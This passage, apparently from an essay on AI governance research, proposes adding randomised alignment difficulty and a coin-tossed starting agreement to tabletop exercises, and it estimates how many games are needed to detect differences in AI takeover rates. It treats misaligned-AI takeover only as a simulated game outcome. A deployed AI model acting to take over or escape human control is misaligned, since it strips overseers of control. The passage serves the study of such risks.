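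Tabletop exercises could become more informative with little extra effort. The organisers could roll dice to decide how hard alignment is, keep the answer from the players, and toss a coin to decide whether the game begins with an agreement. If takeover happened in 28% of games with an agreement and 75% of games without one, about 17 games of each kind would usually be enough to detect the difference. Detecting a drop from 75% to 60% would take about 150 of each. The results would still depend on how realistically people play presidents and chief executives, and on the rules the organisers write for what a misaligned AI can do.
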